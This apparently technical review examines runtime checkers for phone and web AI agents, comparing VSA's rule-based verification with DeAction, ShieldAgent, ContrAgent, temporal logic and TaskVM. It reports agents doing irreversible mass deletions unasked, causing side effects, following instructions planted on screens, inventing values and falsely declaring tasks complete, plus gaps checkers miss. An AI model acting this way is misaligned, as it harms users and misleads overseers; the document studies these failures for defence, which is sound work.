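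It would help to ask the user about an ambiguity only when the answer matters. Cosler and colleagues give "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an ambiguous sentence that a person needs to resolve. With U for "until" and G for "always", its two groupings are (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a). Both are true exactly when a holds either forever or until a moment when b holds, so they are logically equivalent, and asking the user to choose between them would waste the user's time.

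The two specifications for R and S are not equivalent, and a program can find a booking that one allows and the other forbids. The phone could then ask, "Would a table at R at 8 PM be all right?" The user's answer determines which specification to use, and the user never has to see a rule.

That method needs two candidate specifications that differ, so it cannot help with the party of four that nobody mentioned. The developer's declarations could help, because if the app declares a variable for party size and the specification doesn't constrain it, the phone can prompt the user for the number of people. Prompting for every unconstrained variable would be tedious, so someone would still have to decide which ones to ask about.

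## How is an action checked before it takes effect?

Once VSA has its rules, the agent can start work. Each time a trigger reports what a proposed tap would change, VSA enters the new values in its record of the app's state and re-evaluates the predicates that use them.

### One run of the restaurant task

The table shows an agent handling the request for a reservation at R before 7 PM. The agent searches for the wrong restaurant, S, and taps "Reserve" too early. The run is an illustration, with shortened messages, based on the rules Lee and colleagues give for this request. It tracks only the predicates in R₁, the rule for booking, and R₂, the rule for finishing after a successful booking.

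| Step | Proposed action | State change reported | Predicates now true | Verdict | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "S" | `name = "S"` | None | Held, with a warning | The name should be "R" |
| 2 | Search for "R" | `name = "R"` | RestaurantInfo | Passed | Restaurant found; next, choose a time before 19:00 today |
| 3 | Tap "Reserve" (critical) | None | RestaurantInfo | **Blocked** | Reserve still needs a date, a time and availability |
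| 4 | Select 18:00 today | `date = Today`, `time = 18:00` | RestaurantInfo | Passed | Reserve still needs availability |
| 5 | None; the server answers | `available = True` | RestaurantInfo, ReserveInfo | No action to judge | All conditions for Reserve hold |
| 6 | Tap "Reserve" (critical) | None | RestaurantInfo, ReserveInfo, Reserve | Passed | The task still needs a successful result |
| 7 | None; the server answers | `success = True` | All of these and ReserveResult | Task complete | None needed |

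In step 1, the search for S never runs, so the agent doesn't have to navigate back from the wrong restaurant's page. VSA resets `name` to undefined. In step 3, no value is wrong, but VSA blocks the booking because three are still undefined.

The paper leaves unclear whether VSA checks the whole predicate at step 4 or only the values that have just changed. ReserveInfo also has a constraint on `available`, which is still undefined, so the whole predicate is false. Taken literally, the paper's rule that a false predicate brings a warning would make VSA warn about a correct choice of time. But in the conference slides, Lee and colleagues show VSA accepting 4 November as a departure date before the agent has chosen a return date. The table follows the slides, where VSA appears to test only the changed values.

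R₃, the rule for stopping when the restaurant is full, raises a related problem. It requires `available ≠ True`, while R₁ requires `available = True`, so any value the app reports in step 5 makes a predicate in one of them false, even though both rules describe acceptable outcomes. To avoid a pointless warning, VSA would have to warn only about values that fit none of the rules. Lee and colleagues do not explain how VSA handles this case.

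### Warnings and blocks

VSA checks actions at two levels. Predicate-level verification checks single predicates at every state change. Rule-level verification happens only at critical actions and requires every condition of the rule to hold.

Lee and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to buy three apples to explain why a lenient level is needed. If the rule requires `quantity = 3` and the app adds one apple per tap, the first tap would make the quantity 1, so the predicate would be false. If VSA refused every tap that left the predicate false, the agent could never get to three.

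VSA therefore holds back the tap, restores the old value in its record and sends a warning. If the agent proposes the same tap again, VSA lets it through. Adding the second apple may trigger another warning, and adding the third makes the predicate true. If the agent has to repeat both of the first two taps, it would make five proposals to buy three apples.

An agent could also repeat a real mistake. If it searched for S again after the warning in step 1, VSA would allow the search. But `name` would then be "S", so R₁ would block a critical tap on "Reserve" however often the agent repeated it. Lee and colleagues found reflection less consistent, because the judging model sometimes flagged an action and then reversed its judgment when the agent repeated it.

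Making these comparisons with an ordinary program avoids relying on language models to check their own actions, which they are known to do badly. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41 per cent, through confusion about time (62.9 per cent) and errors in arithmetic (33.5 per cent). Nguyen instead had a model propose actions and a symbolic program check them, and this system did not violate its written constraints in 28,080 test episodes.

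### Messages to the agent

VSA sends the agent three kinds of feedback. One of them, roadmap feedback, lists what each rule still requires, and VSA sends it whether or not the last action passed. VSA writes the conditions as numbered steps, using developers' descriptions of their states. After the agent has found R, the roadmap for R₁ ends with "So far, you have achieved step 1."

The roadmap can help an agent that has lost track of its progress. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an agent had to upvote a comment on Reddit. Without feedback, it kept switching the vote on and off because it didn't detect that it had already voted, but it stopped doing this when given the roadmap.

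Soft feedback is a warning given when a predicate-level check fails. It describes the state the predicate requires, as in the slides' flight example: "Return date should be Nov. 9th, but found Nov. 11th". Hard feedback is given when an action is blocked, and it lists every condition of the rule that is not yet met.

These messages are precise because they come from the rules, but any mistake in the rules carries over to them. Suppose the user asked to return on 8 November, but the request was translated into a rule that requires the 9th. If the agent read the request correctly and selected the 8th, VSA would instruct it to choose the 9th, even though the agent might have completed the task correctly without the checker.

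Soft feedback also works only if the agent acts on it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied guards that use a model to predict what an action will do. It found that even a correct prediction does not ensure safer behaviour unless the agent's next decision takes it into account. A VSA block stops the tap even if the agent ignores the message.

### The agent decides what is critical

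Whether a mistake leads to a warning or a block depends on the agent. Lee and colleagues changed the agent's prompt so that it adds a "critical" flag to any action intended to achieve an objective directly. They describe how developers declare states and triggers, but not how an objective such as Reserve would be tied to a particular button, so the agent has to make that connection.

Suppose a button marked "Continue" places the booking, but the agent predicts that it will open a review page. The agent leaves out the flag, so VSA does not test R₁. If the tap comes with a new value that makes a predicate false, the agent receives a warning that it can override. If the tap comes with no new value, like the taps on "Reserve" in the table, VSA re-evaluates nothing and the booking goes through without a warning. The triggers were meant to avoid guesses about what a button does, but the flag depends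 on such a guess by the agent being checked.

Lee and colleagues do not report how often the flag was right. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models recognise risky actions. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions included sending an email, posting a public review and deleting an account. The leading models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recognised fewer than 60 per cent of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on such labels raised the share it recognised from 20 to 76 per cent, which Zheng and colleagues still considered too low for high-stakes use.

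VSA's task is easier, because the agent only has to recognise an action that achieves an objective already named in its rules. Newer models should also do better than those of early 2025, but they can still treat a drastic action as routine. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes Gemini 3 Flash carrying out an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation. The model even deleted a directory it had just created as part of the task. In another case, only a lack of funds stopped a transfer of $5 million. These are selected failures, so they don't provide an error rate.

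A guard can also choose its response without relying on the agent. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a trained model to estimate the risk of each proposed action, then passes, holds or blocks it. It can hold an action when the evidence is uncertain or when risk has built up over several steps. VSA could use a simpler method. The developer already attaches a trigger to the "Reserve" button and could mark the button as critical in the same code. VSA would then test the whole rule regardless of the agent's judgment. If a button places an order on one screen but only turns the page on another, the developer would have to mark the screen as well.

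### Text that matches in meaning

VSA also relies on something other than logic when it compares texts by meaning, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. Lee and colleagues illustrate this comparison with two ways of writing a date. But dates have their own type in VSA's language, and a program can convert both forms to the same date without measuring similarity. The method is more useful for free text, such as the name of a dish or the subject of a message.

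Texts can be similar in meaning but refer to different things, such as "Terminal 1" and "Terminal 2", two branches of a restaurant chain, or two contacts who share a surname. If such a pair scores above 0.7, VSA misses the error. A higher threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also reject more correct matches, such as an airport's full name paired with its three-letter code.

No single threshold can suit both a contact's name and the wording of a message. The verifier in *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents, compares some values exactly and uses a language model to judge whether others are equivalent in the context of the task. VSA's language has both = and ≃, so developers could similarly require exact matches for contacts, account numbers and addresses, and allow approximate ones for free text. Exact matching would sometimes reject a harmless difference in spelling,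 but for a payment that is better than accepting a wrong value.

### Results that arrive afterwards

A trigger can report only data the app already has, so it can't report the values of `available` and `success` until the server responds. Developers can send such updates from any point in the app's code, without intercepting a tap.

In the restaurant task, this works well for availability, because selecting 18:00 is harmless and the answer arrives before the booking. The answer may be out of date by the time the agent taps "Reserve" if another customer has just taken the table. The server would then reject the booking, and R₂ would correctly remain unsatisfied.

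A result that arrives only after a critical action is more serious. Suppose the user sets a limit of 30 euros for a taxi, but the server calculates the fare only when it accepts the order. If the fare is 38 euros, VSA can detect the violation only after the ride is booked, and resetting a value in VSA's record does not cancel the order. The app would have to obtain a binding price and show it before the final tap so that the trigger could report it in time.

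A slow confirmation in step 7 can also lead to a second booking, because the agent may treat its first tap as failed and tap again. All the conditions of R₁ still hold, so VSA would permit the second tap, which would make another booking unless the app prevented it.

### Cost and delay

Reflection adds a model call for every action it checks. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard of this kind for agents that operate computers. Its model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If the action is blocked, the agent proposes another, which must also be checked. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found that guards that also predict an action's outcome often brought substantially higher costs and lower task completion.

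If one reflection call costs *r*, checking a task of *n* steps costs *rn*. VSA instead pays a cost *F* for translating the request at the start, and the later checks cost almost nothing. VSA is therefore cheaper when

n > F / r

If the translation takes three calls and each uses as much compute as a reflection call, VSA uses less compute in total than reflection from the fourth step onward. *F* rises slightly for longer tasks, because they usually come from more detailed requests that need more rules. Comparing texts by meaning still uses a model during the task, but that model only produces vectors and needs very little compute.

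Lee and colleagues report that reflection roughly doubled the total cost of running the agent. Tasks of more than 10 steps could already cost over $1 and take nearly a minute. *믿고 쓸만한 AI 에이전트를 위하여*, a set of Korean slides by Heo, one of VSA's developers, lists 96 per cent for verification cost, evidently the saving compared with reflection. With three translation calls, each costing as much as a reflection call, the saving would be only 92.5 per cent even on a 40-step task, the longest in the tests. Translation calls were therefore probably cheaper, perhaps because they do not need screenshots.

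Each warning or block that makes the agent propose a new action also adds a call to the agent's own model. *The Verifier Tax* measured similar overhead in agents that call software tools directly. Its checks stopped up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, but they made runs longer and used more computing power. The agents seldom recovered after a block. The recovery rate was 21 per cent for one model on simpler tasks and close to zero on complex retail tasks. VSA's messages may make recovery easier because they list the missing conditions.

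In the restaurant run, the agent makes five proposals when three would have been enough. Some of the extra work would have been needed without VSA too, because an agent that had opened the page for S would have needed at least one more action to go back.

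## Which mismatches are caught, and which pass unnoticed?

VSA can respond to a mistake only if the mistake makes part of a rule false. Lee and colleagues do not classify such mistakes, so the classes in the table are derived from the grammar of the rules and how VSA evaluates them. The blocks listed there depend on the agent having flagged its tap as critical.

| Mismatch | Example | Part of the rule that fails | VSA's response |
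|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The agent selects 19:30 | `time < 19:00` | Warning, then a block at "Reserve" |
| Wrong object | The agent searches for restaurant S | `name = "R"` | Warning, then a block at "Reserve" |
| Commitment before a condition is met | The agent taps "Reserve" before the app has reported availability | `available = True`, because the variable is undefined | Block |
| Wrong branch of an "if" | R is full, and the agent taps "Reserve" anyway | `available = True`, because the value is False | Block |
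| Steps out of order | Asked to back up an album and then delete it, the agent deletes it first | The objective BackUp, which is a condition for Delete | Block |
| Task declared done too early | The agent stops before the app confirms the booking | `success = True` in R₂ | No warning or block, but the task does not count as complete |
| Side effect | The agent cancels another of the user's bookings along the way | None | **None** |
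| Needless detour | The agent browses the app's loyalty offers | None | **None** |
| Unspoken wish | The agent books 18:00, though the user's calendar shows a meeting until 18:30 | None | **None** |

For the album in the table, the rule would be `BackUp ∧ AlbumInfo(name = "Rome") → Delete`. BackUp has to come before Delete, but a rule's other conditions can become true in any order.

VSA can detect a wrong value only if the right one was known when the language model wrote the rules. Many tasks ask the agent to copy something from another screen, such as "add the expenses in this photo to my expense app". The model writes the rules before anyone has read the amounts in the photo, so the rules cannot include them. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that opened such a picture, left without viewing it at full size, and typed in invented values. This accounted for 11.8 per cent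 of the classified failures of agents that worked through the Android screen. VSA could check that the agent had saved an expense, but not that the amount was correct.

### Stopping too early

When an agent stops too early, VSA has no tap to block and can only report to the agent what is still missing. If the agent ends the run anyway, VSA treats the task as failed, so the phone could at least avoid showing the user that the table is booked.

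This may be one of VSA's most useful checks, because recent agents often declare a task complete before it is. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* attributed 23.7 per cent of the Android failures it classified to premature termination. Some agents that had to enter several recipes or expenses saved only one and declared the task complete. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks of a system called ParaGUI and found that the system had reported success in 111 of them, although the final state was wrong.

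*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 web tasks, once on the ordinary website and once after changing it. The changes included slow responses, decoys and false success messages, all of which a competent person could work around. For the six agents that read each page as text, 75 per cent of classified failures on the changed websites were runs that the agent declared finished although a change the task required was missing. Depending on the agent, 54 to 85 per cent of the runs declared finished had failed.

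Those rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because about one run in six included a forged success response. VSA would also miss the forgery if the app's trigger passed it on, which is a problem of hidden state.

### What the rules never mention

Yin and colleagues score a run on whether the agent made the required changes and left alone the data it had to preserve. For the task "mark all five unread invoice emails as read", an agent fails if it marks all five but also marks an unrelated message. VSA's rules contain no preservation conditions (requirements that certain data stay unchanged), although developers could add them.

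If the agent cancels tomorrow's booking while reserving a table for today, every condition of R₁ can still hold. VSA would probably not test the cancellation, because cancelling is not an objective in the specification and the agent would have no reason to flag it as critical.

In the tests by Yin and colleagues, such overreach made up 18 per cent of the text-reading agents' classified failures. The share of failures with side effects may be higher, because a run counted as overreach only if the agent had made every required change. A run that missed one email and wrongly marked another went into a different class. The three agents with the highest pass rates also had the largest shares of overreach, between 21 and 26 per cent. Three agents are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that completes the required changes more often fails less often in other ways. As agents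 improve, side effects may make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

A failed run can also do lasting damage by leaving altered files or records behind. Experts in healthcare, administration and business raised this problem in the discussions that led to *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older software. Even when VSA does not count a task as complete, it does not restore the altered files or records.

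Needless detours usually waste only time and computing power. VSA detects them when they affect a variable in the rules. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) reports that an agent asked to turn on Bluetooth may keep tapping the switch on and off. With the rule `Bluetooth(on = True) → Done`, VSA would count the task as complete after the first tap. It would not flag an agent that scrolled up and down the settings page instead. Repeated steps were the largest group of Android failures in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, at 35.9 per cent.

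Unspoken wishes are harder to handle, because the user does care about them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone scenarios in which the right outcome depended on something the user had not said. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of them. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure does not estimate everyday performance. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.1, only 20.5 per cent.

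In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent has to connect the AirPods, switch on mono audio so that each earbud plays the full sound, and correct a volume balance that favours one side. A VSA rule that required only the connection would accept a run that left both audio settings unchanged.

The language model that writes VSA's rules could add constraints for such wishes, as it does when it sets a reservation to today by default. But it works only from the request and the developer's declarations. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, the agent has to look around the phone to find out what the user needs, and VSA's rules are finished before the agent starts looking. An added constraint might also fail the back-translation check, because nothing in the user's request corresponds to it.

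### Judging an action by its purpose

A checker can also test whether an action makes sense as a step towards the user's goal, without comparing values. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to agents that operate desktop computers. The paper defines an aligned action as one that meets three conditions, and names a category of misaligned action for each condition that can fail.

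| Condition for an aligned action | Category if the condition fails | Actions in MisActBench |
|---|---|---|
| It serves the user's instruction, not some other directive | Malicious instruction following | 562 |
| It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences | Harmful unintended behaviour | 210 |
| It can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly | Other task-irrelevant behaviour | 228 |

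An action is aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, even if it is slow, exploratory or unsuccessful.

This definition and VSA's rules can give different results for the same tap. If an agent misreads the request and selects 19:30, the selection could count as aligned under the definition, because the agent is making a genuine attempt and nothing harmful has happened yet. VSA warns about it immediately. Browsing the loyalty offers breaks the third condition in the table but none of VSA's rules.

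### How MisActBench was built

Ning and colleagues made MisActBench to test checkers. It contains 558 trajectories (recordings of agents' runs) with 2,264 labelled actions, of which 1,264 are aligned and 1,000 misaligned. Three people labelled each action independently, and the majority label was used. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were instructed to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly help with the task.

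To collect cases of malicious instruction following, Ning and colleagues ran agents on existing security tests with deceptive instructions planted on the screen, and kept the runs in which the attack succeeded. The same runs contained 158 mistakes the agents made on their own, but only about a sixth of those were harmful, so the researchers synthesised more.

The researchers started with recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks. A language model chose one of 13 templates for harmful behaviour, such as deleting a file or changing a network setting, and adapted it to the files and programs in that run. It also picked a step at which an agent could plausibly go wrong. An agent then carried out the harmful goal as a separate task, and the researchers inserted the essential actions from that task into the original run. They replayed the whole run, so that later screens showed the consequences,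 and checked the result by hand.

In one example, the user wants the subtitles extracted from a video and saved as a file. The agent does this correctly and then deletes the video.

The figures imply that about 280 of the 438 mistakes made without an attacker, including nearly 90% of the harmful ones, come from synthesised runs. MisActBench is therefore a better test of how well a checker recognises those 13 kinds of harm than of how well it recognises the harmful mistakes agents make most often.

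### DeAction

Ning and colleagues built DeAction, a form of reflection that checks every action before the agent takes it. A model first does a quick check and approves actions that clearly serve the request. For the rest, DeAction looks for deceptive instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the outcome and assesses whether it fits the user's goal. If DeAction flags the action, it sends the agent an explanation and prompts it to propose another.

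Ning and colleagues compared DeAction with two earlier methods. Task Shield breaks the request and the agent's actions into small instructions and compares them in pairs. InferAct, introduced in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, infers the agent's apparent task from its behaviour and compares that task with the request. Its developers wanted to prevent accidents such as an unintended "buy now".

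The table gives results for four underlying models. Precision is the percentage of flagged actions that were misaligned, recall is the percentage of misaligned actions that the checker flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Underlying model | Task Shield, F1 | InferAct, F1 | DeAction, F1 | DeAction, precision | DeAction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.4 | 61.6 | 70.7 | 80.1 | 63.3 |
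| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 80.4 | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 65.1 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 66.9 | 62.3 | **82.8** | 89.9 | 76.8 |

The two earlier methods did worse than one would think from their scores. Because 44 per cent of the actions in MisActBench are misaligned, a checker that flagged every action would have an F1 of about 61, and InferAct was never more than four points above that.

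DeAction's precision also depends on this high share of misaligned actions. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it missed 23 per cent of the misaligned actions and flagged about 7 per cent of the aligned ones. At those rates, if only 5 per cent of an agent's actions were misaligned, more than six in ten flags would be false alarms.

DeAction detected 89.9 per cent of malicious instruction following, 73.8 per cent of harmful unintended behaviour and 67.7 per cent of other task-irrelevant behaviour. Ning and colleagues do not say which underlying model produced these figures. It detected mistakes made without an attacker somewhat more often in synthesised runs (72.5 per cent) than in the others (66.5 per cent).

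Some of DeAction's errors are instances of the forward assessment problem. It approved a click that it predicted would change a document's formatting, but the click opened the print dialog. It also flagged a correct click because it misidentified a menu. In another case, it interpreted the action correctly but still misjudged it, flagging an agent for closing a file window that the task did not need.

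Ning and colleagues also used DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant to supervise three agents as they worked. On 50 tasks with planted instructions, the attacks' success rate fell from 60 to 6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42 to 4 per cent for OpenAI's agent and from 32 to 2 per cent for the open model OpenCUA-72B. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they had without DeAction. It flagged 16 per cent of the steps in those tasks, and many of the flags were probably false alarms, but an agent can often continue by proposing a different action. The average step took 28.1 seconds, including 7.2 seconds for checking.

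### Which categories rules would reach

Ning and colleagues did not test VSA, but the way its rules work suggests how it would do on each category.

VSA would stop an agent from following some malicious instructions. It derives its rules from the user's request before the agent reads any screen, so text planted on a screen cannot change them. If planted text leads the agent to send a payment to someone else, VSA blocks the payment because the recipient does not match the rule, and it does not need to recognise the attack. It would miss an attack that led the agent to do something the rules do not cover, such as sharing private information through another app. An attack might also cause the agent to leave out the critical flag, in which case VSA would not block the action.

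VSA can catch harmful unintended behaviour when the harm is a wrong detail in what the user requested, such as paying the wrong amount. The synthesised harms in MisActBench are mostly side effects, and VSA would miss most of them. In the subtitles example, a rule that ended the task as soon as the subtitle file existed could stop the agent from deleting the video after that point, but not before it.

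Other task-irrelevant behaviour would almost always pass, because the rules do not require an action to have a purpose. DeAction was also weakest at detecting this behaviour, though missing it does the least damage.

The tests by Lee and colleagues contain a very different mix of errors. To create wrong runs, they changed a detail in a request and kept the recorded actions the same, in one case replacing "top-selling books" with "newly released books". The actions then conflict with something the user stated, which is the kind of mismatch VSA's rules are designed to detect. A high score on such tests is weak evidence of how VSA would handle the deleted video.

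## How can a specification cover side effects and the order of events?

VSA's rules test the latest values that an app has reported. They cannot express a condition that must hold throughout a run, or one that covers a whole range of values, such as every table before 19:00. The restaurant request already needs the second kind of condition.

### Every slot before 19:00

Rule R₃ lets the agent stop when the restaurant is full. It holds as soon as the app reports a single slot as full, although the user meant every slot before 19:00.

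The quantifier "for every" would close this gap. Suppose R takes bookings at 17:00, 17:30, 18:00 and 18:30. With A(t) meaning that a table is free at time t, the quantified condition is shorthand for

¬A(17:00) ∧ ¬A(17:30) ∧ ¬A(18:00) ∧ ¬A(18:30)

The checker needs four separate values to evaluate it. The ReserveInfo state that Lee and colleagues describe has one variable for the time and one for availability, and each new selection overwrites both. The app would have to report a list of slots, but VSA's six value types don't include lists.

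A Boolean summary variable would avoid changing the language, but the app would first have to learn the user's limit. The time of the earliest free table is a better choice, because every slot before 19:00 is full exactly when the earliest free table is at 19:00 or later. The rule would become:

`RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ Availability(date = Today, earliestFree ≥ 19:00) → Done`

The developer can report this value without knowing anyone's limit. If R is full all day, the app has to report an agreed late value such as 23:59, because VSA treats any constraint on a missing value as false. The developer still has to foresee the question.

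### Rules about a whole run

A checker could also keep a record of what the agent has already seen. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", is designed for this. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that an LTL formula describes a trace, a sequence of observations. Classical LTL assumes that the trace never ends, so LTL_f, the version for finite traces, is a better fit for a phone task, which does end.

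| Operator | True at a given position if | Phone task | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds there and at every later position | Leave the flight on Friday | G(flightDay = Friday) |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds there or at some later position | Send the announcement | F announcementSent |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds there or later, and φ holds at every position before that | Back up the album before deleting it | ¬delete U backedUp |

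VSA can already enforce the order in the album task, but it has no equivalent of the "always" formula for the flight.

"Eventually" offers another way to handle the full restaurant. The condition for stopping could be

F(time = 17:00 ∧ available = False) ∧ … ∧ F(time = 18:30 ∧ available = False)

with one part for each slot. The parts can become true at different moments, so it no longer matters that the app overwrites its values. But the agent has to try every slot, and a table at 17:00 may become free again while it is trying 18:30.

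The operators also differ in when a checker can reject a run. Moving the flight to Saturday would make the "always" formula false whatever happens next, so the checker can block the tap. An "eventually" formula can fail only when the run ends, because until then the agent might still send the announcement. The "until" formula is false as soon as the agent deletes the album without a backup. It is also false if the run ends with neither a backup nor a deletion, which is right if the user asked for a backup. If the user only meant that any deletion must come after a backup, the correct formula is (¬delete U backedUp) ∨ G ¬delete.

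LTL describes the order of events but not the time between them. "Cancel the taxi if no driver accepts within ten minutes" needs an extension such as metric temporal logic, which adds explicit time limits.

### Rules from policy documents

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, use LTL to check web agents against written policies. Their system, ShieldAgent, has GPT-4o read a document such as GitLab's company handbook and extract each policy with its definitions, scope and source. GPT-4o then translates the policies into rules, splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. Human experts may correct the result. One rule from the GitLab handbook is:

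(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬is_authorized_user) → ¬delete_data

This rule has no temporal operator, and neither do the other two GitLab rules that Chen and colleagues give as examples. Each applies to a single moment, so a checker without memory could enforce it.

The translation can also go wrong in a familiar way. The prompt that teaches GPT-4o to write rules includes the policy "only authorized users can access personal data" and gives this as its translation:

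(is_authorized ∧ has_legitimate_need) → access_personal_data

The implication is reversed, so the formula does not forbid unauthorised access. The correct rule is access_personal_data → (is_authorized ∧ has_legitimate_need). VSA avoids this problem by interpreting its rules as permissions.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that kind of action, and models decide whether each predicate is true. Every rule has a weight θ learned from examples. The probability that ShieldAgent gives to a situation is proportional to exp(Σθ), where the sum covers the rules that hold in it. ShieldAgent then compares the situation with and without the action, and allows the action if

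P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where the user of ShieldAgent sets the threshold ε. With a lenient threshold, an action can pass even though it breaks a rule of low weight. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating all of them as absolute would cause many false alarms.

Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent was about 91 per cent accurate on their own benchmark of safe and attacked runs, with false alarms on about 5 per cent of safe runs. GPT-4o, checking the rules one at a time, was about 82 per cent accurate, with false alarms on 15 to 18 per cent. When they used ShieldAgent to give a working agent feedback after each step, the share of its completed GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent.

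### Temporal contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) makes fuller use of temporal logic. Its system, ContrAgent, checks agents that call software tools directly. Each contract combines an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour, both written in LTL_f. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If a refund goes wrong because the service sent bad data, ContrAgent can attribute the failure to the service.

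ContrAgent checks each proposed call together with the run so far, using exact tests of the call's name, its arguments and running totals, without a language model. Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent rejects the call before the tool runs. Before a session ends, it also reminds the agent of any unmet "eventually" requirement.

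Contracts can also limit how many times an action occurs. One example from Xiao and colleagues allows at most two transfers, even though each is acceptable by itself. A similar rule, G(count(Reserve) ≤ 1), would block the second tap on "Reserve" that VSA permits when a confirmation is slow. It would also block a legitimate second attempt after a failed booking, so a better rule would count only attempts that have succeeded or are still pending.

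Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. Company procedures permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures included in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

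ContrAgent blocked nearly all forbidden tasks without making the agent refuse permitted ones. The benchmark suited this method because it supplies each procedure as structured constraints, which are much easier to turn into contracts than ordinary prose. In a separate check, the contracts detected about 75 per cent of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover.

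A phone agent would be harder to supervise this way because a tap may be only a position on the screen, whereas a tool call such as `issue_refund(50)` contains the name of the operation and the amount. An app would need something like VSA's triggers to supply the missing information.

ShieldAgent and ContrAgent also mostly enforce standing policies, which apply to every user and change slowly. An organisation can have experts review such rules once and then use them thousands of times. A request such as "move my briefing to Wednesday" needs its own rules within seconds, and they are used only once, so the results for these two systems do not show how well a model would write them.

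*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LTL specifications for individual tasks to test agents rather than to stop them. Three AI agents generated 200 ordinary tasks with specifications and 800 attacks. In one example, an agent editing a document runs a script that secretly creates a folder, and a later step deletes the folder. A check of the final files finds nothing wrong. The paper's method records the relevant facts after every event, so the folder violates an "always" formula forbidding it as soon as it appears.

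On a phone, an agent might likewise cancel a flight by mistake and then rebook it. The final booking shows the right day and time, but the user may have lost their original seat or a cheaper fare.

### Desired, preserved and observed state

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, make preservation conditions part of each task. Their prototype, TaskVM, works through the screens of ordinary apps and describes a task with three sets of facts. The desired state contains the values that the user wants the agent to establish. The preserved state contains facts that must not change. The observed state contains what the apps currently display. A task counts as correctly done under this condition:

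Valid ⟺ (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so the apps must show both the new values and the protected old ones.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a user who wants to postpone a project briefing by one day. The agent has to change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a settled flight booking as it is. The table adds invented days and a run in which the agent also moves the flight.

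| Fact | Desired | Preserved | Observed before | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing in the calendar | Wednesday | | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Briefing in the announcement | Wednesday | | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Flight | | Friday | Friday | **Saturday** |

Before the run, the observed state satisfies the preserved state but not the desired one. After the run, it satisfies the desired state but not the preserved one, so the task is invalid both times. Rules like VSA's, which cover only the briefing, would accept the final state.

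In the example, a colleague may also ask for a different date while the agent is working. TaskVM numbers each version of the goal and discards any action the agent proposes based on an old version. It cannot recall an action it has already sent to the app, so an announcement sent with the wrong date needs a correction.

The condition protects the flight only if someone has listed the flight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to work out what may change and what must stay the same. A stricter default would protect everything outside the desired state, but apps change constantly for harmless reasons. For example, new messages arrive, and moving a calendar entry may properly release a meeting room. The checker would also have to reopen every protected record to look for changes.

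Unlike VSA's language, the formal definition cannot directly express "any time before 19:00" or "if the restaurant is full, do nothing", because it gives each desired variable a target value. Its condition also refers to only one observed state, so it would accept the run in which the agent cancelled the flight and booked it again. The formula G(flightDay = Friday) would reject that run if the checker had recorded the cancellation.

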